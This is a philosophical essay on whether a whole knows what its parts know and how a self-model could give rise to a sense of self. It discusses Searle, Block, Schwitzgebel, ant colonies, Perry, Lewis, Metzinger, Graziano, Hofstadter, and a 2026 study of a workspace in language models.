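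In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model, a different kind of system from the brain, has something that functions like a workspace. According to MindBlog's summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers measured how activity inside the model affects its later output, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. They argue that these concepts are available for report and flexible reasoning, while most of the model's processing does not involve them.

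That the model can report these concepts is the least surprising part of the finding, because the method selects activity by its effect on what the model writes. More important is the evidence that the model also uses the same concepts in reasoning it doesn't write down. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine the finding using workspace theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which followed several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while the report was still changing.

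Even a complete workspace in a language model would not convince everyone that the model was conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory look at the causes and effects in the physical chips that run the model, and they think ordinary computers have very little integrated information whatever program they run. Chalmers would still ask why broadcasting information should come with experience. A concept in the workspace may also have nothing to do with the system that contains it, as with the announcement on the train.

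## Whether what the parts know is known by the whole

When the announcement on the train enters the woman's workspace, we would naturally say that she knows where she is. But so far we have only described what processes in her brain can do, so attributing knowledge to her is a further step. The claim about self-awareness involves the same step, from parts that have information about a system to a system that knows itself.

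What is true of every part may or may not be true of the whole. If every brick in a wall is made of clay, then so is the wall, but if every brick weighs two kilograms, the wall weighs much more. Let $K_i\,p$ mean that part $i$ knows that $p$, and let $K_W\,p$ mean that the whole, $W$, knows it. The inference is then

$$K_1\,p,\ K_2\,p,\ \dots,\ K_n\,p \quad\text{therefore}\quad K_W\,p.$$

It doesn't follow from logic alone that a whole knows what its parts know. That depends on whether knowledge is more like being made of clay or more like weighing two kilograms. A statue whose parts are all clay is itself clay, but a statue whose parts each weigh two kilograms weighs more than two kilograms. If $p$ is a fact about $W$, self-awareness also requires the system to know that the fact is about itself, which the patient in bed 4 did not know.

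### Twelve men and one sentence

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. Each man thinks of his word as hard as he can. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however tightly you pack the men together.

James attacked the theory that every atom has a speck of consciousness and that these specks fuse into minds like ours. He argued that things never combine by themselves. Muscle fibres pull together only because they are attached to the same tendon, and if they were cut loose, they could contract just as hard without moving anything. Similarly, if a hundred feelings came together and a consciousness of the group arose, that consciousness would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The first hundred might trigger it by some law of nature, but nobody could deduce the new feeling from them.

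He also compared the mistake to confusing $a^2 + b^2$ with $(a+b)^2$. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 4, the first is 25 and the second is 49. The difference is $2ab$, which you can't calculate from $a$ or $b$ alone. In the same way, thinking of $a$ and $b$ together requires one thinker who has both.

This is a good argument against the inference as it stands, but it doesn't show that a whole can never know anything. James himself thought that a single conscious state could correspond to the activity of the brain as a whole. He pointed out that cutting the paths between the auditory centre and the rest of the cortex separates the words a person hears from their other ideas. If bits of mind could combine on their own, cutting these paths shouldn't stop them.

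Now suppose that every man learns the entire sentence. There are still only twelve knowers. Each man might also know that the others know it, which would help them coordinate, but this gives each man more knowledge without adding a thirteenth knower. So the inference fails even when every part knows everything the whole is supposed to know.

The group can also do without this knowledge. Suppose the sentence is "When the bell rings twice, close the gate and open the window." One man counts the rings and raises a flag at the second. Another closes the gate when he sees the flag, and a third opens the window. None of them has heard the sentence, and the man at the gate may not know that there is a bell, but the group does exactly what the sentence requires. In a limited, functional sense the group knows what to do, although no member knows it. (Whoever assigned the jobs presumably did, much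 as people chose the labels for the smart bricks.)

### Whether parts can know anything

Another objection is that the inference starts from nonsense, because it makes no sense to say that a part of a person knows something. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made this charge in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). According to a review of the book, their targets include Crick's claim that the brain believes things, Blakemore's that it knows things, and Damasio's that it makes decisions.

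Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Hacker later accepted, with Harry Smit, that it is an incoherent way of speaking rather than an invalid argument, and so not strictly a fallacy (their abstract appears in *The Mereological Fallacy*, 2026).

Bennett and Hacker (2006) explain in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* that an aeroplane flies but its engines don't. Some words do apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. But they argue that knowledge is a complex set of abilities that an animal shows in what it does, so "the knower is also the doer." A scientist may be able to derive information from a brain, as she can from a tree's rings, but that doesn't mean the brain or the tree has knowledge.

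The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that simpler parts can have simpler versions of a capacity. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes Dennett's approach as attributing increasingly simple psychological capacities to parts of the brain. Dennett thinks that part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door a few feet ahead, much as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she really understands what doctors are. This fits Minsky's rule that the theorist must keep replacing clever parts with simpler ones.

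Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can point to her father's office and say the doctor is in there, whereas part of a brain can't point, answer questions or look under the sofa for the cat. They joke that a brain is at least as similar to an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents.

The joke is unfair. Suppose part of a woman's brain keeps track of where the door is while she looks away, and helps to steer her through it. That part does some of what a belief would do, and we can predict what will go wrong if it is damaged. The wrinkles on the sea don't help us predict anything about brains. Still, Bennett and Hacker are right that calling this "knowledge" without qualification can cause confusion, and the case of the ants doesn't depend on the word.

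Dennett's reply therefore defends the premise that the parts know something, but it doesn't show that the whole knows it too. Even if a thousand parts each sort of know something, the whole they form may not fully know it. Bennett and Hacker are more helpful here because they judge whether the whole knows something by what it can do.

### The man who memorised the rules

Judging a system by what it does can mislead us, because it might behave as if it knew something without knowing it. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that this could happen with any computer program that seems to understand stories.

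Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back in response to others. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same rules would do, but he doesn't understand a word of the story.

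According to the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. This reply will appeal to anyone who believes that a whole can know what none of its parts knows.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be just a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system couldn't either.

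But this conclusion relies on another invalid inference, this time from the whole to the part. A woman's immune system may be able to distinguish two viruses that she can't tell apart. The computer scientist John McCarthy's *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) defends the systems reply and compares the man who has memorised the rules to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. The interpreter may contain nothing about chess while the program it is running plays chess very well.

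Searle anticipates the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the Chinese one knows only which "squiggle" follows which, but this describes how the symbols look to the man, and the dispute is about whether there is any other point of view. His stronger point is that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think that the system understands. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so we need a principled way to avoid saying that it understands too.

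In another version of Searle's Chinese room, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. But the speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in the speaker's brain does. Searle says that brains have causal powers that the pipes lack, but he doesn't specify which powers matter.

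The man is in a good position to tell whether he understands a story, so the thought experiment is strong evidence that someone can follow a process that produces intelligent answers without understanding those answers. It is much weaker evidence about the system, because imagining ourselves as the man doesn't tell us what, if anything, the system understands, just as imagining ourselves as the man at the gate doesn't tell us what his group can do.

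### A nation in place of neurons

Searle's argument is about understanding. The philosopher Ned Block (1978) raises a similar doubt about experience in *The China Brain*. He argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is defined by its role, which is roughly its causes and effects.

Block first imagines a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show what is reaching the senses. One man's only task is to press output button 191 and change the card to "M" when the card shows "G" and light 17 is on. Each of the others has a similarly simple task, and together they make the body behave as you would. Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who control an artificial body for an hour. They communicate by two-way radio and see the current state displayed on satellites.

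By assumption, this system has the same functional organisation as you. If someone stepped on the body's left foot, the system would pull the foot away and complain. It would therefore have all the systemic self-knowledge you have, although no citizen would need to know whose foot it was or what the system was doing. Block thinks there is still a prima facie doubt (one that stands unless answered) about whether the system would feel anything.

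One could say the same about a brain, since a lump of grey matter doesn't look as if it could feel pain either. Block replies that we know brains can have experiences because we have both brains and experiences, but we don't know this about the nation. He also points out that people designed the nation to imitate you, so we can explain its screams without supposing it is in pain. That removes one reason to think it feels pain without giving us a reason to think it feels none, since an artificial heart also imitates a real one and still pumps blood.

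According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that the simulation would need at least $10^{30,000,000}$ homunculi, or little men, so our intuitions about a billion people are irrelevant. The number easily gets that large if every combination of state and input needs its own man, because even 100 million on-off units have more possible states than that. But the citizens could imitate neurons instead. With about 100 billion neurons and a billion people, each person would imitate a hundred. They would be extremely slow, but Block doesn't think speed matters, because we might meet intelligent creatures who seemed almost motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films.

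Block's example is good evidence that having an experience and having a certain functional organisation are different concepts, since we can know everything about the organisation and still wonder about the experience. But it is poor evidence about whether the nation would feel anything, because our intuitions about minds developed through contact with people and animals, and we have little reason to trust them about a billion people with radios. Block claims only that the example puts the burden of proof on functionalists.

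### Whether the United States is conscious

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) uses this kind of case to argue against the intuition. Materialists think that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised. Schwitzgebel argues that they should also accept consciousness in rabbits, and in aliens who behave much as we do, whatever is inside them.

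Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who look like woolly mammoths and settle on Earth. They go to school, marry, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare. We then discover that each one's head and hump contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. None of the insects knows who Shakespeare was. He thinks it would be prejudice to deny that the aliens are conscious just because of the insects. If they are conscious, then a conscious being can be made of separate creatures, and it doesn't need to be cleverer than a rabbit.

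He argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually consider important. It responds to threats and opportunities, and its members exchange an enormous amount of information. He estimates that a human brain has $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^3$ connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections in total. The country has about $3 \times 10^8$ people, each with around $10^8$ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one in 300 of these cells is responding to something that people have done, that also gives $10^{14}$. The country also represents itself, since the Census Bureau counts its population and the Pentagon monitors its own actions.

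The match between the two numbers is not very impressive, because it depends on the choice of one in 300 and treats a cell in the eye as equivalent to a connection between people. Schwitzgebel accepts that the amount of information isn't enough and that it must be organised in the right way, so his argument rests mainly on the claim that the country is organised for flexible, goal-directed action.

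Several philosophers have tried to avoid the conclusion by denying that a conscious being can be made of other conscious beings. Hilary Putnam stipulated something like this for pain, and integrated information theory's exclusion rule has a similar effect. Block objected that, on this view, you would cease to be conscious if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even though your behaviour stayed the same. François Kammerer defends a subtler restriction in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that the restriction appears ad hoc, among other problems.

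Chalmers suggested a better objection, without endorsing it. Most of what the United States can do may come from what individual Americans can do, and relatively little from how they are connected. In an extreme case, two clever people inside an alien's hump might control it by talking to each other. Their intelligence would explain almost all of the alien's intelligent behavior, so we would have little reason to think there was a third mind. An alien with ten million simple insects in its hump is different, because its intelligence has to come from the insects' interactions.

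Schwitzgebel's argument makes it hard to dismiss group consciousness merely because it sounds strange. But it gives us little reason to believe that the United States is conscious unless we are already confident that the features on his list are sufficient for experience.

### Groups with aims but no experience

In 2018 the philosopher Christian List answered Schwitzgebel by separating agency from experience. A company or a court can represent its circumstances, pursue goals and act on both, which is enough to make it an agent. List argued that such a group can do all this without there being anything it is like to be that group.

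Earlier work by List and Philip Pettit explains why a group's view need not be the view of its members. Suppose a company will build a bridge only if the bridge is safe, affordable and legal, and three directors have to decide:

| Director | Safe? | Affordable? | Legal? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
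| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on each condition and accept whatever follows, it will build the bridge even though every director thinks it shouldn't. This is the reverse of the case of the twelve men, in which every man knows the sentence but there is no further knower.

The procedure can also make the company better informed. If each director has an independent 80% chance of being right about each condition, a majority will be right about a given condition roughly 90% of the time. It will be right about all three roughly 72% of the time, compared with 51% for a single director. The company's conclusion can therefore be more than a convenient description of what its members think.

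List's case against group experience is more tentative. He relied on integrated information theory and argued that people's brains are far more integrated than the groups they belong to, so under the theory, the people are conscious and the group is not. This part of his answer depends on that theory being right. But even without the theory, the company's voting rule by itself gives us no reason to think that the company feels anything.

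### What an ant colony knows

An ant colony passes Chalmers's test better than the United States does. No single harvester ant can manage the colony, so the ants must regulate foraging largely through their effects on one another. But the colony doesn't hold conversations or describe its feelings, as Schwitzgebel's mammoth-like aliens do, and his argument depends heavily on those abilities.

List's approach fits more easily. Without taking a position on what a colony feels, we can say that it detects how foraging is going and adjusts its workforce. In some species, a colony can discriminate better than its members. In 2013 Takao Sasaki and colleagues gave *Temnothorax* ants a choice between two nest sites. Colonies chose the better site more often than isolated ants did when the difference between the sites was small, but less often when it was large. The researchers' model explains both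 results by positive feedback, which combines weak information from many ants but can commit the colony to a bad site too early. Because the colony makes different mistakes from a single ant, there is good reason to attribute the discrimination to the colony.

*The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness* (2019) makes a similar comparison with illusions. Only a small fraction of a person's neurons may process a misleading image, and it makes no sense to say that any of those neurons was fooled, although the person was. In the same way, a colony might be subject to an illusion that fooled no individual worker. The paper argues that colonies meet many of the conditions people have proposed for consciousness, and recommends applying theories of consciousness to them. Anyone whose theory counts everything with certain features as conscious must then either accept that colonies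 are conscious or explain what they lack. This test is useful for showing what a theory implies, but not whether the implication is true.

The absence of a central ant also doesn't settle whether a colony knows anything. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, notes that Dennett often compares a human mind to a termite colony because he thinks largely independent subsystems produce a person's behaviour without central supervision. On that view, if lacking central supervision prevented a colony from knowing anything, it would prevent a person too. Luiz do Vale Fonseca, in *É a colônia de formigas um organismo consciente?* ("Is the ant colony a conscious organism?"), argues that if a colony is a genuine organism, it has some kind of experience, but that this depends on how its members are integrated. His argument leaves open whether the ants' actual interactions integrate them enough.

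### When the whole is the knower

The whole functionally knows what its parts know only if that information guides what the whole does. The smart-brick guitar with the cut neck fails this test because nothing it does depends on the answer its bricks still hold. The whole must also be able to combine information from different parts when a task requires it, which split-brain patients often can't do.

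The group with the gate and the window passes both tests, but only for one task. If someone asked it to close the gate at three rings, it would fail until somebody reassigned the jobs. A woman who knew the sentence could adapt at once, and also explain the rule or notice that it was a bad one. A whole therefore has more functional knowledge the more varied the tasks it can use the same information for. This becomes functional self-knowledge when the information is about the system whose actions it guides. A harvester colony has a little functional self-knowledge in how it regulates foraging.

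We need a separate argument to show that a system has experience, because Block's nation has as much functional self-knowledge as a person and we can still doubt that it feels anything. A functionalist who says that the right organisation is enough must specify that organisation and accept that any nation or colony that has it also has experience. Someone who thinks that experience also requires living tissue or a certain kind of integration must justify that requirement by something other than the fact that it excludes ant colonies.

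## How a model of the system could become a sense of self

When a harvester ant colony sends out fewer foragers, it is responding to information about itself. We can tell because we know which colony the ants belong to, but nothing in the nest needs to register that the information is about that colony. Two thought experiments from 1979 show that a system with a much more detailed self-model could also fail to know that the model is of itself.

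### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He wanted to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter, but he couldn't catch up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was following.

John Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which is another first-person belief. A longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store", has the same problem.

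In another version, there are mirrors at the ends of the counter. Perry sees his reflection, mistakes it for someone else and says, correctly, "He is making a mess." This belief is about John Perry and comes from looking at him, but it makes him speed up.

Perry concludes that we must distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, but each has a belief about a different person. That state leads each of them to check their own cart. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

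In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, including where each god lives and what he throws, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis infers that some knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and that someone could know every fact about the world and still lack it.

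In terms of entropy, each god has no uncertainty about the world but one bit of uncertainty about which god he is, if both seem equally likely. A more detailed description of the world can't remove that bit, because it would be the same for both gods.

The gods' situation may not be possible. If one of them decided to raise an arm and saw an arm go up on the tallest mountain, he would know he was the god who lives there. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, which would explain why they can't tell where they are looking from. But they must also be unable to connect their decisions with the results, which makes them very unlike animals. The example still shows that a system can have a perfect description of itself without knowing that it is the system described.

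In 2013 the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that there is nothing special about "I" here. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, and the shopper could be making the same kind of mistake about himself. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone cannot resolve puzzles about oneself. They seem right, because someone could tell Lois that Clark Kent is Superman, but the two gods already have all information of that kind.

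### Learning about oneself from the inside

Ordinary creatures rarely have the gods' problem. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) describes a soldier, Elwood Fritchey, who has lost his memory and identity tags. When the hospital gives him a list of soldiers with some facts about each, he can't say which one he is. But when a nurse brings food, he knows that he is hungry and whose mouth to put it in.

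Perry explains this by how the information arrives and what actions it guides. Hunger normally informs an animal only about itself, and an animal's eating movements normally feed only that animal. Perry calls knowledge gained and used in these ways primitive self-knowledge. A chicken has some when it sees corn in front of it, walks forward and pecks, and it doesn't need a word or a concept for itself. The connection could fail, though, since a mad scientist could wire your stomach to someone else's brain, so that she felt fuller as you ate.

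The list of soldiers is different because Elwood would use it in the same way to learn about anyone on it. Perry compares a person's idea of herself to a file, which begins with what she learns through hunger, touch and the other inner channels. Once Elwood finds out which name is his, what the list says about him can go into his own file and affect what he does. The patient in bed 4 had read about her allergy on a chart, but the fact was not in her mental file until she thought "that's me". Some animals seem able to add what they see in a mirror to their own files.

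Robots could have the same problem. Suppose two identically built robots each contain a complete plan of both, which shows that robot A has a broken front leg. Nothing in the plan indicates which robot is reading it. If each sends a command to its own front leg, the one whose sensors detect no movement can conclude that it is A. The four-legged robot of 2006 didn't have to work out which robot it was, because its self-model was based on its own sensors and controlled its own motors.

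For control, then, a suitable connection is enough to close the gap. Perry says he never claimed that the brain must contain a mental equivalent of the word "I", although in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) he maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally intended. But people also have a sense of being someone, and several theories try to explain where it comes from.

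### A model that seems to be the real thing

In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that nobody has ever been or had a self. There are organisms, and some of them have models of themselves. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, explains how such a model could produce the experience of being a self:

1. The system combines its information into a single model of the world, which attention, memory and the control of action can all use.
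2. The model presents whatever it contains as happening now.
3. The system can't recognise the model as a model, because its attention has no access to the earlier processing that produced it. Metzinger calls this transparency. Someone looking at a book seems simply to see the book.
4. The model comes to include a transparent model of the system as a whole. The system can't recognise this as a model either, so it takes the contents to be itself.
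5. The model also represents relations between this self and other things, as when someone experiences herself as hearing the refrigerator behind her.

The first three steps are supposed to produce experience of a world, but not of a self. The fourth adds the self, and the fifth adds a first-person perspective. For Metzinger, the sense of self therefore depends partly on missing information, because people can't experience their self-models as models. If they could, they would no longer feel that they were selves in the usual way.

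*Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) illustrates the self-model with phantom limbs. Ramachandran's patient Philip felt that his missing left arm was still there but frozen. Philip put his right hand into a box with a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where his left hand would have been. When he tried to move both hands, he felt the phantom move, though he knew he had no left arm. Since the arm was missing, whatever he felt moving was part of a model. This is good evidence that people experience a model of their body as the body itself, but it doesn't show that the same process produces the sense of being someone.

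A transparent representation of oneself isn't enough to give a system a sense of self, because it can appear to be of someone else. When Perry looked in the supermarket mirror, he seemed to be aware simply of a man, not of a representation in his brain, but he didn't realize that the man was him.

Metzinger can answer that the figure in the mirror was not part of Perry's self-model. He holds that the self-model differs from every other representation because it receives continuous input from inside the body. But this is close to Perry's own solution, and it means that the inner connection explains why the self seems to be me. Transparency would then explain only why the self seems so real.

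In a related objection, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker distinguishes seeing the world from one's own position, as a dog does, from thinking of oneself as having a position, as a person can. She doubts that theories like Metzinger's explain the second ability. Metzinger calls her criticism interesting and lucid. He also distinguishes the two abilities and begins with the simpler one, so her objection counts mainly against treating his five steps as a complete account.

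Metzinger also accepts that parts of the self-model can be active and useful without being conscious. In his view, information about the whole system becomes conscious only if it enters the model of the world that the system as a whole can use.

### A brain that claims to be aware

Graziano's attention schema theory starts from a narrower kind of self-model, the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Attention is the process by which some signals in the brain outcompete others for processing. The model leaves out the neurons and the competing signals, and represents attention as something like an invisible inner power that takes hold of things and makes them vivid.

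Suppose a woman is looking at an apple. Her brain has a model of the apple and a model of herself, and the attention schema links the two. When someone asks her about the apple, the systems that control speech use this information, so she says she is aware of it. If they ask what this awareness is, she describes it as an experience that doesn't seem physical, because that is how the schema represents attention.

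In *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013), Graziano compares this to a man convinced he had a squirrel in his head. We need to explain how the man's brain arrived at that description and why he was so sure of it, not how his neurons produced a squirrel. The main dispute about illusionism is whether the same is true of experience. The comparison is slightly unfair to the woman, since attention really is occurring in her head, and Graziano agrees that her description is a rough account of something real.

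The theory explains what people say they have when they are aware, but it doesn't explain as much about how they know that the awareness is their own. Graziano thinks that people use similar machinery to attribute awareness to others, and even to a ventriloquist's puppet. So the brain needs some way to distinguish "I am aware of the apple" from "he is aware of the apple". The natural answer is that only the first description receives signals from the brain's own attention and helps to control it.

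If that connection failed, a person might have an accurate description of her own attention but attribute it to someone else. This would be like Perry's mistake with the mirror, except that she would be mistaken about her thoughts instead of her body.

### A symbol that feeds on its own activity

Hofstadter's account is the closest of the three to the idea of a self made of many parts. In one dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), an anteater talks with his friend Aunt Hillary, an ant colony. He draws trails in the soil, the ants rearrange themselves, and he reads her reply in their new paths. The ants are not intelligent and know nothing about the conversation. Groups of ants form signals, and patterns of signals form what Hofstadter calls symbols, which stand for things in the world. Aunt Hillary's thoughts consist of the activity of these symbols.

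In the same way, Hofstadter thinks, a brain has symbols for dogs, friends and places, and each becomes active when the person sees or thinks about the thing it stands for. One symbol stands for the person herself. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he explains how this symbol could become an "I". A child acts, notices what happens and connects the results with her symbol for herself. The symbol then influences what she does next, which gives her more results to notice. Over the years it becomes more complex and stable, until it seems to be the cause of everything she does. She can't perceive the neurons involved, so the best explanation she has for taking a biscuit is "I wanted it".

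Hofstadter compares the "I" to a marble he once seemed to feel when he squeezed a box of envelopes. There was no marble, but each envelope was slightly thicker where its flaps met, and together these thicker spots felt like something small, round and hard. The feeling was a reliable sign of a real pattern, even though he was wrong about what was there.

Hofstadter knows that a loop is not enough to produce a sense of self. A video camera pointed at the screen showing its own picture produces an endless corridor of screens, but the camera doesn't recognise anything. Perry's supermarket example also contains a loop. His walking made the trail thicker, and the thicker trail kept him walking, but he still thought someone else was making it.

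To close the gap, the system has to detect that it is causing the changes. Perry could have done this by standing still for a minute and checking whether the trail stopped growing. Hofstadter's theory allows for this, because the symbol for the self becomes active when the person acts and not only when something happens to her. But then the important feature is the comparison between what the system does and what it observes, and a fairly simple robot could make that comparison. The years of growing complexity aren't needed to explain why a person's idea of herself is about her, though they may explain why it is so rich.

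### Noticing one's own mistakes

In *Consciousness as Self-Function*, Perlis starts from Perry's problem and argues that an agent needs a self to correct its mistakes. Suppose you believe that John is old because his hair is grey, and then learn that he is 25. To notice that you were wrong, you have to treat "John is old" as something you believed, distinct from John himself. Without this distinction, you could replace one belief with another, but you wouldn't know that you had made a mistake.

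This seems to exclude too many people. In a study by psychologist Alison Gopnik, three-year-olds saw a closed candy box, said it contained candy, and then found out it contained pencils. When asked what they had thought before it was opened, they said "pencils", a mistake that four-year-olds did not make. Three-year-olds are surely conscious, so Perlis requires only that a system distinguish what it is doing now from what it was doing a moment ago.

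He also wants a special kind of self-reference. Imagine a robot called Ralph with a broken arm. If its memory contains "Ralph's arm is broken", it may order a new arm just as it would for any other robot. Adding "I am Ralph" doesn't help unless something connects "I" to this robot, and adding "'I' means the robot with this serial number" has the same problem. Perlis thinks the series can end only with an act of reference that refers to itself, as in "I am now thinking about this very thought". He proposes three conditions for this:

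- The system models an action as it performs it.
- The modelling is part of that same action.
- The model includes the fact that it is part of the action.

Perlis mainly uses deadlines to argue that a robot needs this ability. If Ralph must order the arm within 24 hours, it has to limit the time it spends planning. But keeping track of the time also takes time, and so does keeping track of that. Perlis concludes that Ralph must treat all of this, including its thinking about time, as the activity of one system.

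The argument is not convincing, because the extra time need not be a serious problem. Suppose Ralph needs 60 minutes to plan, and each layer of monitoring takes a tenth as long as the one below it. The total is

$$60 + 6 + 0.6 + \dots = \frac{60}{1 - 0.1} \approx 66.7 \text{ minutes}.$$

Ralph can set aside 67 minutes and ignore all the layers after the first few. An alarm that interrupts everything at a fixed time would be even simpler and would need no representation of Ralph's thoughts.

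Perlis admits that he can't define strong self-reference precisely, and his conditions are quite easy to meet as they stand. A program could meet them by writing "This entry records its own writing" in a log, which would provide the action, the model and the self-reference. He would object that the sentence refers to itself only because somebody reads it that way. But to exclude it, he would have to say how the program must use the entry, and then the connection to the program's own actions would matter more than the circular content.

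### Predicting one's own thoughts

In 2024, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered a different explanation of why a brain would have a self-model. He thinks the cortex constantly learns to predict what will happen next, including which of its own concepts will become active. A baby who often sees cars forms a concept of cars, and then learns to expect them when she looks at a street.

But people also think about cars when there are none around, perhaps because they want to go for a drive. Nothing outside the head predicts these thoughts. The only way for the learning process to improve its predictions is to model what is happening inside the brain, so a self-model develops without anyone designing one. (In the classifiers that learned to predict their own activity, researchers had added this as a separate task.)

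The cortex can usually handle only one thought at a time. According to Byrnes, the self-model represents this limit as a kind of container, "awareness", that holds one thing at a time. The thought "the apple is on my mind" is therefore different from a thought about the apple. No model inside the brain can predict everything the brain will do, so the self-model also represents part of the process as an entity whose workings it can't predict. People experience this entity as a self that makes decisions.

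Byrnes credits Graziano with clarifying his thinking, but his explanation doesn't require the model of awareness to be useful for controlling attention. His explanation also connects the model to the right system automatically, because the model has to predict the activity of the brain that contains it. Even so, a brain could treat the unpredictable source of a thought as somebody else. Byrnes thinks this happens when people hear their inner speech as a voice from outside. His account needs to explain why most people attribute most of their thoughts to themselves.

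The account allows for so many different self-models that it is hard to say what would count against it, but it does make one fairly clear prediction. Byrnes says that a purely passive observer would have no reason to learn a self-model, because its concepts would become active only in response to the world. To test this, researchers could train two similar predictive systems, let only one act and direct its attention, and check whether only that one developed a model of its own processing.

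### A man who kept his sense of self

If the sense of self depends on a model, where in the brain is that model? Many researchers had pointed to three regions of the cortex: the insula, which receives information from inside the body, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. In 2012 Carissa Philippi and colleagues described a man known as patient R, who had lost most of each region on both sides of the brain after a viral infection about thirty years earlier. About 10% of his insula and 1% of his anterior cingulate cortex remained.

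R could recognise himself in mirrors and photographs, and could tell when he had caused an action. He described his personality consistently over time and could reflect on his own thinking. But the infection had also damaged his memory systems. He had severe amnesia, which left gaps in his knowledge of his own life. In this he resembled Elwood, who had lost much of his past but still knew which person he was.

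One patient is enough to show that a region isn't essential for an ability, if that region is really gone. R's case is therefore strong evidence that an adult can have most forms of self-awareness without these three regions working normally. The regions may still contribute to self-awareness in other people, because R's brain had decades to adapt. Some tissue also survived, although the researchers found it to be abnormal and largely disconnected.

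Philippi and colleagues suggest that self-awareness emerges from interactions among many areas, including the brainstem, the thalamus and regions towards the back of the cortex. R's case fits this suggestion but doesn't establish it. He might have kept his sense of self because the infection spared the one region that is essential to it. The brain might also keep similar information in two or three places. The information could then survive damage to one of them, but this wouldn't mean that every part of the brain has it.

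The case also doesn't settle which theory of the self-model is right, since Metzinger, Graziano and Hofstadter could all say that the relevant model survived. R's case is a greater problem for anyone who thinks a self-model feels like oneself because of the bodily signals reaching the insula, though such signals also pass through the brainstem.

### When a few units meet the conditions

In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner proposed a test for theories of consciousness, which they called the small-network argument. The test is to build the smallest network that meets a theory's conditions for being conscious. For many theories, a handful of units is enough. Either this tiny network is conscious, which few people would accept, or the theory has left something out.

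For example, five units can meet a minimal version of Graziano's conditions. Two carry signals, one from the left and one from the right. A third selects one side and blocks the other, which is a very simple form of attention. A fourth records which side is selected, but nothing about how the selection works. If the signal from the selected side stops, the network uses this record to switch to the other side. The fifth unit uses the same record to light up a sign that reads "I am aware of something on the left" or "I am aware of something on the right".

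This network has a simplified model of its own attention, which it uses for control and as the basis for its claims. The model is connected to the right system. The network also meets Metzinger's requirement of transparency, since a network that can't recognise anything can't recognise a model as a model. A log entry of a few words seems to meet Perlis's conditions.

Defenders of these theories could object that the example leaves out most of what the theories require. Metzinger requires a single model of the world that many different processes can use, and he has more constraints than the five steps above. Graziano could say that the sign doesn't express a claim, because the network doesn't understand what "I" or "aware" means. These objections are reasonable, but they have to be specific about what is missing and how much of it is needed. If the network lacks a model of the world, for example,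 we could give it a world with two places in it and ask how many more it would need.

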